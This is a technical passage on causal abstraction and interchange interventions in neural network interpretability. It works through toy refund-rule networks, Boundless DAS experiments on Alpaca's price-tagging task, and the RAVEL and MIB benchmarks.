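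The effect of raising a total can depend heavily on how the increase is distributed between its components. Suppose the total is the sum of two components, and that one extra unit of the first raises the outcome by 1, while one extra unit of the second raises it by 2. If an intervention increases the total by one unit, with d going to the first component and 1−d to the second, the outcome rises by d + 2(1−d) = 2−d. In their simulations, Tsao and colleagues vary d from −2 to 2, where a negative value means that the first component falls while the second rises by more than one unit. The effect of the same one-unit increase then ranges from 4 down to 0.

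Researchers usually can't see this range in their data. They often estimate a treatment's effect with an instrumental variable, which changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. One study that Tsao and colleagues cite uses restaurant prices this way to estimate the effect of calories on body weight. In the simulations, the instrument moves both components equally, so the method targets an effect of 1.5 whatever the intervention does. That value is correct only if the intervention also splits the increase equally.

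The distribution doesn't matter in one case, when each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total. Every way of raising the total by one unit then has the same effect. Tsao and colleagues call this proportional aggregation, and in their linear setting it is the counterpart of a harmless merge. They consider it a strong assumption. In the case of education, it would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises wages as much as an extra year of high school.

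The two proposals differ on what the lottery may depend on. Tsao and colleagues require an intervention to cut the components off from their usual causes, because otherwise a correlation could be mistaken for an effect. In the insurance example, this would give both companies the same mix of cheap plans. Xia and Bareinboim's lottery keeps the link between company and plan. Tsao and colleagues accept that a weaker requirement may sometimes be appropriate, so the choice seems to depend on what the person intervening can control.

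Researchers have to choose the lottery before they see the results. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show that if we accept an action as the intended intervention only when its outcome matches the model's prediction, no experiment can refute the model. Someone who claims that total cholesterol causes heart disease could then dismiss every diet that raised the total and protected the heart, saying it caused the wrong kind of increase.

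### Merging and compensation

A network can also combine the two conditions in a way that isn't a merge of the checks at all. Suppose its inner unit computes the score

S = (30−days)/10 + 2·B

and its output unit grants a refund when S is at least 2. This looks similar to the count, since it adds a term for the date to a term for the seal and compares the sum with a cutoff. For unopened items, it even gives the right answer every time, because the score reaches 2 exactly when the customer bought the item within the last 30 days. For opened items, the date has to supply the whole 2 points, which it does up to day 10.

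| Purchase | (A,B) | Score | Decision by score | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days ago, unopened | (1,1) | 4.5 | refund | refund |
| 5 days ago, opened | (1,0) | 2.5 | refund | no refund |
| 20 days ago, opened | (1,0) | 1.0 | no refund | no refund |
| 40 days ago, unopened | (0,1) | 1.0 | no refund | no refund |

The network wrongly refunds opened items that the customer bought at most 10 days ago. In the network's calculation, a very recent purchase compensates for a broken seal. Under the written rule, an item can only pass or fail check A, and passing by a wide margin has no extra effect.

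The two opened items in the table show why no merge of A and B can describe this network. Both items have the check results (1,0), but one gets a refund and the other doesn't. Any merged variable m(A,B) has the same value for both, so it cannot lead to two different decisions. The network follows a different procedure, which includes a 10-day test that the shop never wrote down. It grants a refund if the item is at most 10 days old in any condition, or if it is unopened and at most 30 days old.

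Unlike the choice between a pair and a verdict, this difference shows in the network's outputs, so an auditor can find it by testing opened items of different ages, without looking at any inner unit. The opened items have to include very recent ones, because the network would get a perfect score on a test set in which they were all more than 10 days old.

The network can add up points without letting a recent purchase make up for an opened seal. If we give the seal 4 points instead of 2 and raise the cutoff to 4, an opened item never reaches the cutoff, because the date contributes at most 3 points, on the day of purchase. An unopened item reaches the cutoff exactly when it is at most 30 days old. The network now makes every decision correctly, and it implements the verdict model if we translate scores of 4 or more as "pass" and lower scores as "fail".

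But it doesn't implement the pair model. An opened item on the day of purchase and an unopened item after 40 days both score 3, although they fail different checks. If the shop also needs a reason for refusal, the score isn't enough.

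## What swap tests can and cannot tell apart

We know what the inner units of the pair, count and verdict networks hold because we built them. Someone studying a trained network doesn't start with this knowledge, but they can pick a site, a group of the network's variables swapped as one block, and see how swapping it changes the decision. Each hypothesis about the site's contents predicts a decision after every swap, so a swap can distinguish two hypotheses only if they predict different decisions.

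### Predictions for one site

A_b and B_b are the results of the two checks on the base, and A_s and B_s are the results on the source. If the site carries A alone, the swap replaces A_b with A_s and leaves B_b unchanged, so the decision becomes A_s∧B_b. If the site carries the verdict, the count or the pair, and the output depends on nothing else, both results come from the source and the decision becomes A_s∧B_s. If the output doesn't depend on the site, the decision remains A_b∧B_b.

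The table applies these formulas to the four swaps in which base and source differ on both checks. Each purchase is written as its two check results, (A,B).

| The site carries | Decision after the swap | Base (0,1), source (1,0) | Base (1,0), source (0,1) | Base (0,0), source (1,1) | Base (1,1), source (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | A_s∧B_b | refund | no refund | no refund | no refund |
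| B alone | A_b∧B_s | no refund | refund | no refund | no refund |
| Verdict | A_s∧B_s | no refund | no refund | refund | no refund |
| Count | A_s∧B_s | no refund | no refund | refund | no refund |
| Pair | A_s∧B_s | no refund | no refund | refund | no refund |
| Nothing | A_b∧B_b | no refund | no refund | no refund | refund |

If one of these hypotheses is true, the four swaps show whether the site supplies A, B, both or neither. For example, a refund after the first swap means it supplies A alone. But the rows for the verdict, the count and the pair match each other in every column. They would also match in the twelve swaps the table leaves out, because they share one formula.

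One swap can distinguish more hypotheses when the network has more than two possible answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives an example with multiple-choice questions. The base question labels its four options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the site carries the position of the correct option, the base run should answer "A", its fourth label, after the swap. By the same reasoning, swapping a site that carries the answer letter would produce "D", and swapping an irrelevant site would leave the answer at "C".

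### When everything passes through the site

The three identical rows are a case of a general result. Suppose every path from the input to the output runs through the site. Let h(x) be the state of the site on input x, and let g be the function that the rest of the network applies to that state. The network's ordinary output on x is then g(h(x)). After a swap, the site holds h(s), where s is the source, so the output is g(h(s)), the network's ordinary output on s, whatever the base is.

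This argument holds whatever h computes. The swap returns the source's answer whether the site holds a pair, a count, a verdict or the thousands of numbers in a whole hidden layer.

All three merged models predict that a swap at such a site will produce the correct decision for the source. The swap therefore succeeds exactly when the network's decision on the source is correct, so IIA equals the network's accuracy on the sources. If the network is right 99% of the time, the pair, count and verdict hypotheses all score 99%, and someone who already knows the accuracy learns nothing more about the site's contents.

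Researchers often discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that they don't mistake an ordinary error for a failed hypothesis. This is sensible, but if a site is the only route to the output, discarding those inputs raises its score to exactly 100%, whatever the site holds.

Geiger and colleagues connect such sites to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Neurons completely mediate a change of input if copying their new values into the old run changes the output as much as changing the input does. Finding such neurons is the goal of much mediation research on neural networks. The matching high-level model is a three-variable chain from input to neurons to output, whatever the neurons compute.

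A successful swap shows where the decision passes. In a trained network, we don't know in advance whether a site is the decision's only route, and a site that carries only part of the decision would fail some of the tests. For example, if we take the network with separate units and test its first unit as though it held the verdict, only twelve of the sixteen ordered pairs of purchases give the predicted result. A high score for a merged variable is therefore evidence of where the network carries the decision, but not of the form the decision takes there. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* treats replacing a network's whole activation vector at some location as a rather crude baseline because a single vector probably carries many variables at once.

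### Discriminating pairs

To find out whether a site carries A alone or a merged variable, we need discriminating pairs, which are pairs of base and source for which two rival hypotheses predict different outputs after the swap. The predictions here are A_s∧B_b and A_s∧B_s. If the source fails A, both predict a refusal. If base and source agree on B, the two formulas give the same value. The predictions differ exactly when the source passes A and the two inputs differ on B. There are two kinds of such pairs:

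- The base is unopened, and the source is recent but opened. If the site carries A, the swap should give a refund. If it carries a merged variable, there should be no refund.
- The base is opened, and the source is recent and unopened. If the site carries A, there should be no refund. If it carries a merged variable, the swap should give one.

Random pairs often belong to neither kind. Suppose that a share p of purchases passes A, a share q passes B, the two checks are independent, and we draw base and source independently. The source passes A with probability p, and the inputs differ on B with probability 2q(1−q). A site that carries only the verdict therefore scores

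1 − 2pq(1−q)

under the false hypothesis "this is A". For a site that the output doesn't depend on, the discriminating pairs are those where the base passes B and the inputs differ on A, so it scores 1 − 2pq(1−p) under the same hypothesis. The figures below are arithmetic from these definitions, not measurements.

| Pass rate of A | Pass rate of B | Verdict site tested as A | Irrelevant site tested as A |
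|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 95% | 50% | 52.5% | 95% |

The scores in the first three rows rise because most swaps exchange one acceptable purchase for another. A network with only a verdict unit would also score 91%, so that score does not show that the network has a separate check A. On the discriminating pairs alone, the verdict site scores 0% and a site that carries A scores 100%.

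The last row shows that a test set can be good against one rival and poor against another. When nearly all items are recent and half are open, random swaps expose a verdict site but rarely an irrelevant one, because base and source seldom differ on A. Experimenters should therefore choose pairs and report scores separately for each rival.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about language models in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on four tasks. It fixes the sources for every base because the choice of sources largely defines what a test measures. One task asks a model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the source sentence replaces one of these names with a random one, the test only measures whether the model prefers the correct name to a random one. Some of the benchmark's sources keep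 the base's correct answer and others change it.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a misleading score of this kind in a trained network. They fine-tuned GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, to compute (o₁∧o₂)∨o₃, where each of the three conditions compares two symbols in the input. Each condition was true half the time, and the model reached 99.7% accuracy. They then tested a hypothesis they knew was too simple, whose only variable was the final answer. Their search found a location in the network where this hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78.

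The swaps succeeded mainly among inputs where o₁∧o₂ was false. For those inputs the final answer equals o₃, so a site that carries only o₃ can be mistaken for one that carries the final answer. At such a site, the swap gives the wrong prediction for 3 in 16 random pairs, so the false hypothesis should score 81%, close to what Li and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues located the problem by sorting swaps instead of averaging them. Two inputs are interchange-consistent if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. They drew a graph with a line between each interchange-consistent pair, then searched for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible lines were present. They then trained a classifier to predict which inputs belong to the set. In the logic task, a classifier given only the truth values of the three conditions could predict this for new inputs.

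The same idea applies to a verdict site mistaken for A. Swaps between two unopened items always succeed, because A∧B equals A when B is 1. Swaps between two opened items also succeed, because the item is refused under both hypotheses. Swaps between an opened and an unopened item fail whenever the source passes A. The failures therefore occur only when the two items differ in the state of the seal, which is the check the hypothesis left out, and an average success rate of 91% would have hidden this pattern.

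### A third check

Suppose the shop also requires a receipt (check D) and grants a refund only if A, B and D are all 1. Three checks can be grouped in five ways: all separate, all together, or two sharing a variable while the third has its own (three ways). Four checks can be grouped in 15 ways, and five checks in 52.

A swap can test the grouping {A,B},{D}. For the site that supposedly carries A and B, we choose a source that passes both checks but has no receipt, and a base that fails both but has a receipt. If the site carries exactly A and B, the network combines the source's two passes with the base's receipt and grants a refund. If the site carries only A, the network refuses the refund because the base's opened seal still fails B. If the site carries all three checks, the network refuses the refund because the source has no receipt.

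The same method works for any set of checks. We choose a source that passes exactly the checks the site is supposed to carry, and a base that passes exactly the others. The swap then gives a refund if the site carries exactly that set, and not otherwise. The first three checks have eight possible sets, including the empty one, so eight swaps are enough to tell them apart. The four columns of the first table show this method for two checks.

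However, these swaps only show which checks the network carries together. A site that carries A and B may store them as two separate results, a count or a single verdict. A and B affect the output only through this site, so swapping its contents gives the same output in all three cases.

A pair of inputs can easily fail to tell groupings apart, as the addition example from the first section shows. With (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,6) as the source, copying the stored sum gives 4+5+3=12 if the network adds x and y first, 1+5+6=12 if it adds y and z first, and 4+2+6=12 if it adds x and z first. Each source number is 3 larger than the corresponding base number, so it doesn't matter which two we copy. With (4,6,9) as the source, the results for the three groupings are 13, 16 and 15, so one swap is enough to tell them apart.

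Li and colleagues chose their logic task because it allows different groupings. The formula (o₁∧o₂)∨o₃ always has the same value as (o₁∨o₃)∧(o₂∨o₃), but only the first contains o₁∧o₂ as a step. Since they trained the network only on inputs and final answers, it could have learned either. Using swaps, they found a near-perfect match for o₁∧o₂ inside the network, which supports the first formula.

### Two sources

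Geiger and colleagues' definition of an interchange intervention allows several sources, each supplying a different part of the model. In the network with separate units, we can copy A from one purchase and B from another into the run for a third. Suppose the base is an opened item bought 40 days ago, the source for A is an opened item bought 5 days ago, and the source for B is an unopened item bought 40 days ago. The shop would refuse to refund any of the three, but the fine model predicts a refund after the swap. This experiment is impossible in the pair, count and verdict networks, because a single unit can take its value from only one source.

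Changing both checks together can expose a route that swaps of one check miss. Suppose we add a third inner unit to the network with separate units. It holds 1 if the purchase fails both checks, and the output unit refuses a refund whenever this unit holds 1. The extra unit is redundant on ordinary runs. It also has no effect when we swap only one check, because if the base fails both checks, the check we left alone still blocks the refund. All 32 single-check swaps, sixteen for A and sixteen for B, therefore agree with the fine model.

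If we now replace both results in the run for a purchase that fails both checks, the third unit still holds 1, so the network outputs no refund where the fine model predicts one. The base and the two sources can each be any of four kinds of purchase, which gives 64 possible swaps of both checks, and 4 of them fail. IIA for these swaps is therefore about 94%, and the fine model isn't a constructive abstraction of this network.

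Copying both units from one source that passes both checks would also have exposed the third unit. Separate sources are more useful when no real purchase produces a particular combination of results, because the experimenter can create that combination by copying each unit from a different purchase.

### A second output

If the network only outputs a decision, no choice of sources can distinguish a pair site from a verdict site, but a second output can make this possible. Suppose the network must also give the reason for a refusal, as in the previous section. The base is an unopened item bought 40 days ago, and the source is an opened item bought 5 days ago. Both get a refusal, so the swap leaves the decision unchanged whether the site holds the pair or the verdict.

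If the site holds the pair and supplies the information for both outputs, the swap changes the reason from "bought too long ago" to "opened". A verdict site holds 0 for both purchases, so the swap changes nothing.

If a swap changes the reason the network outputs, the site must distinguish the two ways of failing. An unchanged reason doesn't show that the site merges them, because the site may hold both check results and use them only for the decision, while another part of the network supplies the reason.

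We can tell a count from a verdict if the network also outputs the number of failed checks. If the base input fails both checks and the source input fails one, swapping a site that stores the count and feeds this output changes the number from 2 to 1, whereas swapping a site that stores only the verdict leaves it at 2. A swap can reveal only distinctions that affect an observed output. Retraining a network to add this output may change what it stores, so the result may not apply to the original network.

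### Layer by layer

The result of a swap test also depends on the layer. A network might first compute A and B in separate units, then combine them in a verdict unit, and finally copy the verdict to its output. In the first inner layer, swapping the unit for A gives the results predicted for A. In the second, every swap returns the source's answer. Someone who tested only the second layer might conclude that the network never separates the checks, although the fine model is a constructive abstraction of the network. The alignment uses the two early units and puts the verdict unit in the remainder.

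Li and colleagues found a similar order in their trained network. The variable o₁∧o₂ had a near-perfect match in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5, at an earlier position in the text. When they sorted the swaps at this earlier location, the missing distinction was o₁ on its own. The network apparently represents part of the conjunction before the whole.

The earliest layer where a swap succeeds isn't necessarily the best evidence. Any network that makes correct decisions passes a test that changes only the day count in the input, and swapping a hidden unit that only relays the day count gives the same result. The definition of an alignment accepts such a unit as a counterpart of A because it allows many of the unit's values to map to the same "yes".

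To tell whether the unit holds the date or the result of the check, we have to compare its values across inputs. A unit that holds the result has the same value for items bought 5 and 20 days ago, while a unit that copies the date has different values. To find out whether the network computes the two documented checks separately, we have to look at the layers after it turns the date into a yes-or-no result and before it merges that result with the other one.

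### What swaps leave open

An interchange intervention can only set a site to a state that some real input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* treats interchange abstraction as a separate relation, in which the network and the high-level model need to agree only under these interventions. This is weaker than constructive abstraction, which also covers settings that no input produces.

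The difference matters when one check entails the other. Suppose the shop replaces the check for an unopened seal with "bought within the last 60 days". Every item that passes the 30-day check also passes the 60-day check, so a pair unit never holds the value for (1,0) on a real purchase. If it did, the output unit might wrongly grant a refund. No swap would uncover this mistake, because no source can supply the value. The pair model could therefore be an interchange abstraction of the network without being a constructive one.

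If the two checks have separate units, the experimenter can create the missing combination by running the network on an item bought 90 days ago and copying in only the unit for A from a run on an item bought 5 days ago. The fine model predicts a refusal, because the second check still fails. If the network grants a refund, its later layers don't use the second check. But the first unit could still be described as holding either A or A∧B, because the two have the same value for every real purchase.

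Even where swaps can reach every state, IIA compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* bases a practical method on this limitation. The investigator lists the possible answers and states which one a swap should produce, instead of writing a complete algorithm. On the MIB benchmark, this worked about as well as training an alignment in the usual way with the same amount of data and computation.

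A direct comparison of internal states can rule out a hypothesis that has passed every swap. When Geiger and colleagues construct an alignment for swap tests, they give each state of a site the value the high-level variable has on the same input. They point out that this construction fails if two inputs produce the same state but require different high-level values. This is why the count network doesn't implement the pair model, even though the pair hypothesis has perfect IIA on that network. In large trained networks, two inputs seldom produce exactly the same state, so the experimenter has to decide how small a difference to ignore.

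Finally, failing to find a site that carries A alone in a language model doesn't prove that the separate check is absent. A search covers only certain locations and certain translations of the network's state. In the 20-degree example from Geiger and colleagues, every swap succeeded only after a rotation, and a rotation may not always be enough. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues expect that some features may only be accessible through non-linear translations.

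## An experiment with two boundary checks in a language model

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues looked for two yes-or-no checks inside Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Until then, researchers had applied causal abstraction only to small networks trained for a single task. Alpaca was an off-the-shelf model that followed instructions in ordinary English, and nobody had trained it to keep the two checks separate.

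### The price-tagging task

Wu and colleagues prompted Alpaca to say yes if an item's price was between two amounts, such as 3.50 and 8.50 dollars, and no otherwise. They then gave the item's price. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. They kept the two bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside this range. Within it, Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Even a task with this accuracy was hard to find in 2023. They tried tasks in mathematics, logic and programming on several open models, and mostly failed to find one that required an intermediate step and that the models did well.

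The task has the same form as the refund rule. L is 1 if the price is at or above the lower bound, and U is 1 if it is at or below the upper bound. The answer is yes when L∧U is 1. The only structural difference is that no price can fail both checks, so (0,0) never occurs on a real input.

Wu and colleagues compared four causal models:

- **Left boundary** has one inner variable, L. Its output step combines L with a direct comparison of the price and the upper bound.
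- **Left and right boundary** has both L and U, and its output is L∧U.
- **Midpoint distance** computes the midpoint of the two bounds and the distance from the price to that midpoint. It answers yes if the distance is at most half the gap between the bounds. Wu and colleagues searched only for the midpoint variable.
- **Bracket identity** stores both bounds in one variable, and its output step compares the price with them.

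All four always give the correct answer, so Alpaca's outputs can't show which one it follows. The instruction can't show this either, because it specifies only the question, whether the price lies "between" two amounts, and not the steps for answering it. A model can follow the instruction equally well by measuring the distance to the midpoint or by checking each bound.

### How Boundless DAS searches for a variable

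In each of its 32 layers, Alpaca has a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol in the prompt). The result of a check may be spread over many of these numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which comes from the same paper as the network with the 20-degree rotation, therefore learns a rotation of the vector. After the rotation, swapping a block of coordinates should have the same effect as swapping the high-level variable. The experimenter has to choose the size of the block, and trying every size up to 4,096 would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation.

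The search works on one layer and one token at a time. It repeats four steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Choose a base, a source and a high-level variable, and use the causal model to work out the answer after the swap.
2. Run Alpaca on both inputs and rotate the two vectors at the chosen place.
3. Copy the variable's block from the source vector into the base vector, rotate the result back, and let Alpaca finish its run.
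4. Adjust the rotation and the edges of the block to make the predicted answer more likely. Alpaca's own weights stay fixed.

The edges need some care, because a coordinate is either inside a block or outside it, and a training method that works by small adjustments can't handle such a jump. Boundless DAS therefore begins with blurred edges. If a block runs from edge b₁ to edge b₂, coordinate k belongs to it with weight

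sigmoid((k−b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂−k)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A coordinate with weight 0.3 takes 30% of its value from the source and the rest from the base. During training, β falls from 50 to 0.1 and the edges become sharp. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, so each rotated coordinate comes entirely from one run.

They searched layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also searched the token just before the price, where Alpaca hasn't yet processed the information needed to compute the answer. They trained each search on 20,000 examples and tested it on a separate set of 1,000. Because training can get stuck in a poor solution, they ran it from three random starting points and reported the best result. Every swap used a single source.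 When the causal model had two variables, they gave both blocks the same size and moved one variable in each swap.

### Working through a swap

Suppose the base has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.00. The price passes the lower check and fails the upper one, so L=1, U=0 and the answer is no. The source has bounds of 2.00 and 7.00 and a price of 5.00, which passes both checks.

If we move U from the source to the base, both checks are 1 and the answer becomes yes. If we move the midpoint instead, it changes from 6.00 to 4.50. The price of 9.00 is then 4.50 from the midpoint, which is more than half the gap between the base's bounds (still 2.50), so the answer stays no. Because the two answers differ, this is a discriminating pair for the upper check and the midpoint.

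It doesn't distinguish the upper check from the verdict, because copying the source's verdict also gives yes. A source with the same bounds and a price of 1.00 does distinguish them, because that price fails the lower check and passes the upper one.

| Variable moved into the base | Source price 5.00 | Source price 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower check L | no | no |
| Upper check U | yes | yes |
| Midpoint | no | no |
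| Both bounds | no | no |
| Verdict L∧U | yes | no |

With the second source, only the upper check gives yes. Wu and colleagues describe a swap of this kind for the lower check. Their base has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and their source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The answer is no for both inputs, but moving L from the source to the base changes the base's answer to yes.

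In the experiment, Boundless DAS ran a separate search for each hypothesis, looking for the block that behaved most like L in one search and most like the midpoint in another. The scores therefore compare the best fit the search found for each model, rather than how well a single block fits all four.

### The scores

The table gives the highest IIA Wu and colleagues found for each model across all layers and tokens, and the approximate score when a random rotation replaces the learned one.

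| Causal model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Both boundary models score at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a run that would have given a wrong answer. The other two models start from a higher baseline because fewer of their swaps should change the answer, and the search improves their scores much less. On a scale where the random rotation is 0% and Alpaca's accuracy is 100%, the midpoint model reaches 40%, the bracket model reaches 48%, and both boundary models pass 100%. Taking the highest of many scores inflates the results for all four models, so it doesn't explain a gap this large.

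For the boundary models, the scores are high around layer 10 at a token shortly after the price, drop for the next few tokens, and are high again in later layers at the last token. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca computes the checks at the earlier token and copies the results to the last token before it answers.

A search with millions of adjustable numbers might create a pattern that the network doesn't use. Wu and colleagues tested this by running Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. It reached an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the more common answer (66%). They also found blocks that made the random model say "dog" and "give" instead of yes and no. But the IIA of these alignments fell to 0% when the researchers changed the prompts or moved the alignments to a second random model.

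The alignments in Alpaca held up under such changes. An alignment for the lower check, found using only the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, scored 0.95 on the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. The two-check alignment scored 0.83 both when unrelated sentences preceded the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. In the true-or-false test, the scores dropped mainly in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca seems to combine the result with the word it is about to produce.

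The case against the other two models is weaker than the case for the boundary checks. The bounds come before the price in the prompt, so Alpaca could store the bracket or compute its midpoint at an earlier token and look it up later. The search began just before the price and would have missed this. The bracket model almost has to succeed somewhere, because a layer near the input that relays both bounds would meet its requirements. The model's low score shows that Alpaca doesn't carry the bracket in a form the search could find from the price onwards. Stanford's 2023 project summary, *Scaling interpretability with LLMs*, warns that the method can rank proposed alignments, but that failed alignments don't support firm conclusions.

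### A verdict would have fitted both algorithms

None of the four models has a variable for the verdict. Adding one would not have helped distinguish the boundary-check algorithm from the midpoint algorithm, because both simplify to the same verdict model.

For a price *p* and bounds *l* and *u*, the midpoint is m=(l+u)/2 and half the gap is h=(u−l)/2. The midpoint algorithm answers yes if |p−m| ≤ h, which means m−h ≤ p ≤ m+h. Since m−h equals *l* and m+h equals *u*, this is the same as l ≤ p ≤ u, which holds exactly when L and U are both 1.

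In the boundary algorithm, the answer depends on L and U only through L∧U, so we can merge them into a yes-or-no verdict. In the midpoint algorithm, the answer depends on the distance |p−m| and on h only through whether |p−m| ≤ h, so we can merge these into a verdict too. We can also marginalize the midpoint, which affects only the distance. Both algorithms then reduce to a verdict that the output copies.

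A network that followed either algorithm would pass every test of the verdict model, so Wu and colleagues could tell the two algorithms apart only by looking for variables that the verdict model leaves out.

A network that uses the midpoint algorithm does not carry out the two documented checks separately, because no step determines that a price passes the lower check and fails the upper one. A price 1 dollar below the lower bound is the same distance from the midpoint as a price 1 dollar above the upper bound, although they fail different checks.

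### Why one check and two checks both pass

Marginalizing U in the model with two checks gives the left-boundary model, in which the output step compares the price with the upper bound directly. Any network that implements the two-check model therefore also implements the left-boundary model. When L is swapped, both models predict an output that combines L from the source with U from the base.

The left-boundary score of 0.90 is therefore not evidence for or against a separate upper check. A network could compute L without forming a separate yes-or-no result for the upper bound. The two-check model's score of 0.86 does support two separate variables, because testing that model also involves swapping U. Wu and colleagues suggest that this score is slightly lower because aligning several variables at once is harder.

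We can ask how well a verdict site would have done if someone had tested it as L. A price is either below the bounds, within them or above them, which gives nine combinations of base and source. The predictions for L and for the verdict differ in three of them:

- The base is below its bounds, and the source is above.
- The base is within its bounds, and the source is above.
- The base is above its bounds, and the source is within.

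If all nine combinations were equally common and the network made no mistakes, a site that carried only the verdict would score 0.67. The block scored 0.90, so it is unlikely to carry only the verdict. But the combinations may not have been equally common, and separate scores for these three would have been stronger evidence.

Using one source also leaves part of the definition untested, because constructive abstraction covers interventions on several variables at once, including copying L from one run and U from another. For example, the base can have a price below its bounds, with L copied from a run whose price is above its bounds and U copied from a third run whose price is below its bounds. The original answer is no in all three runs, but the two-check model predicts yes after the swaps. The block for L might carry a trace of U, and vice versa. Each trace could be too weak to change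 the answer in a single swap, but the two together could change it.

The blocks were large enough to hold such traces. In successful searches, each variable took up 5–10% of the representation, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 coordinates, although a yes-or-no result needs only one. Wu and colleagues describe even a perfect score as evidence for a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only correct one.

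### Predicting mistakes on new versions of the task

If a network uses the two checks, their state should help predict when it will make a mistake. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a later model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their version of the price task asked whether an item cost between two amounts drawn from 0 to 20. The model answered 96% of the ordinary questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 91% when they replaced the dollar sign with another currency and to 80% when they added typing errors, though neither change affects the correct answer.

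To predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly, the researchers copied the state of a check from that question into several questions the model had already answered correctly. If the resulting answers matched those of the two-check model, they predicted a correct answer to the new question. They call this counterfactual simulation. They measured its success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5.

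On ordinary questions, a probe that read the last token of the prompt scored highest, at 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. With the new currency, the probe fell to 0.63 and the model's confidence did no better, while counterfactual simulation still reached 0.86. The probe had apparently relied on signs of success specific to the original wording, whereas the state of the checks remained informative when the wording changed.

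So the two checks are more than a pattern that fits one set of swaps. But Huang and colleagues took their causal models from earlier work, so they didn't test the two checks against the midpoint or the verdict. They also found that a high IIA doesn't guarantee good predictions of whether the answer will be correct. Swapping some blocks in early layers had strong effects, but those blocks predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them successfully even when it later makes a mistake.

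### Moving one attribute and leaving the others alone

The price task has a single yes-or-no output, which is the only evidence of whether swapping L left U unchanged. A stricter test would check each variable separately. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that does this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city has a country, a language, a continent and other attributes, and a researcher can prompt the model for any of them.

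Suppose the base prompt is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo. An experimenter copies the block that supposedly stands for the continent. If the prompt asks which continent Paris is in, the answer should change to Asia. If it asks what people in Paris speak, the answer should remain French. The benchmark scores both requirements:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value.
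- **Iso** is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes at the base's values.

The overall score is the average of the two. In the language model Llama2-7B, copying the whole vector, which moves every attribute at once, scored about 40%. DAS scored 56.5% on cities and other entities absent from its training data, and 57.3% on new wordings.

Standard DAS is trained only on swaps that should change the answer, so nothing in its training discourages a block that also moves other attributes. Huang and colleagues found that the blocks it learned for any attribute of a city also tended to change the continent and the time zone. When they added training swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, the scores rose to 60.1% and 65.6%, and the continent and the time zone became much easier to separate from the other attributes. A block that moves a check may therefore be larger than necessary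 and may move something else too. The two-check search in Alpaca was partly protected against this because every predicted answer also depends on the base's other check.

Some attributes remained entangled even with the extra training. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language and continent were separable. This may reflect how Llama2-7B stores such facts, but the search covered only the last token of each name, so separate representations may exist elsewhere.

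Separation can also increase with depth. For a city's country, Iso rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. Facts about a city need to remain available for different questions, so merging them in later layers is less useful than merging the parts of a conjunction.

The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues includes the country, continent and language tasks. Half of its base prompts ask about the attribute the experimenter moves, and half ask about a different one. A swap that moves every attribute should therefore be right about half the time. The table gives the score at the best layer, in percent.

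| Attribute moved | Gemma-2 2B, DAS | Gemma-2 2B, whole vector | Llama-3.1 8B, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85 | 62 | 83 | 62 |
| Country | 67 | 57 | 64 | 53 |
| Language | 70 | 56 | 70 | 57 |

DAS does better than copying the whole vector in every case, but it is far from completely separating country and language. Other variables are easier: in simple multiple-choice questions, DAS could move the position of the correct option or its letter with a best score of 91% to 100%, depending on the model.

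The benchmark also shows a clear failure for the carry in addition, the 1 that is carried when the last digits add up to 10 or more. If the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS reached at most 65% for this variable in Llama-3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the models lack this variable or store it in a form that rotations can't isolate.

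### From two inputs to one sum

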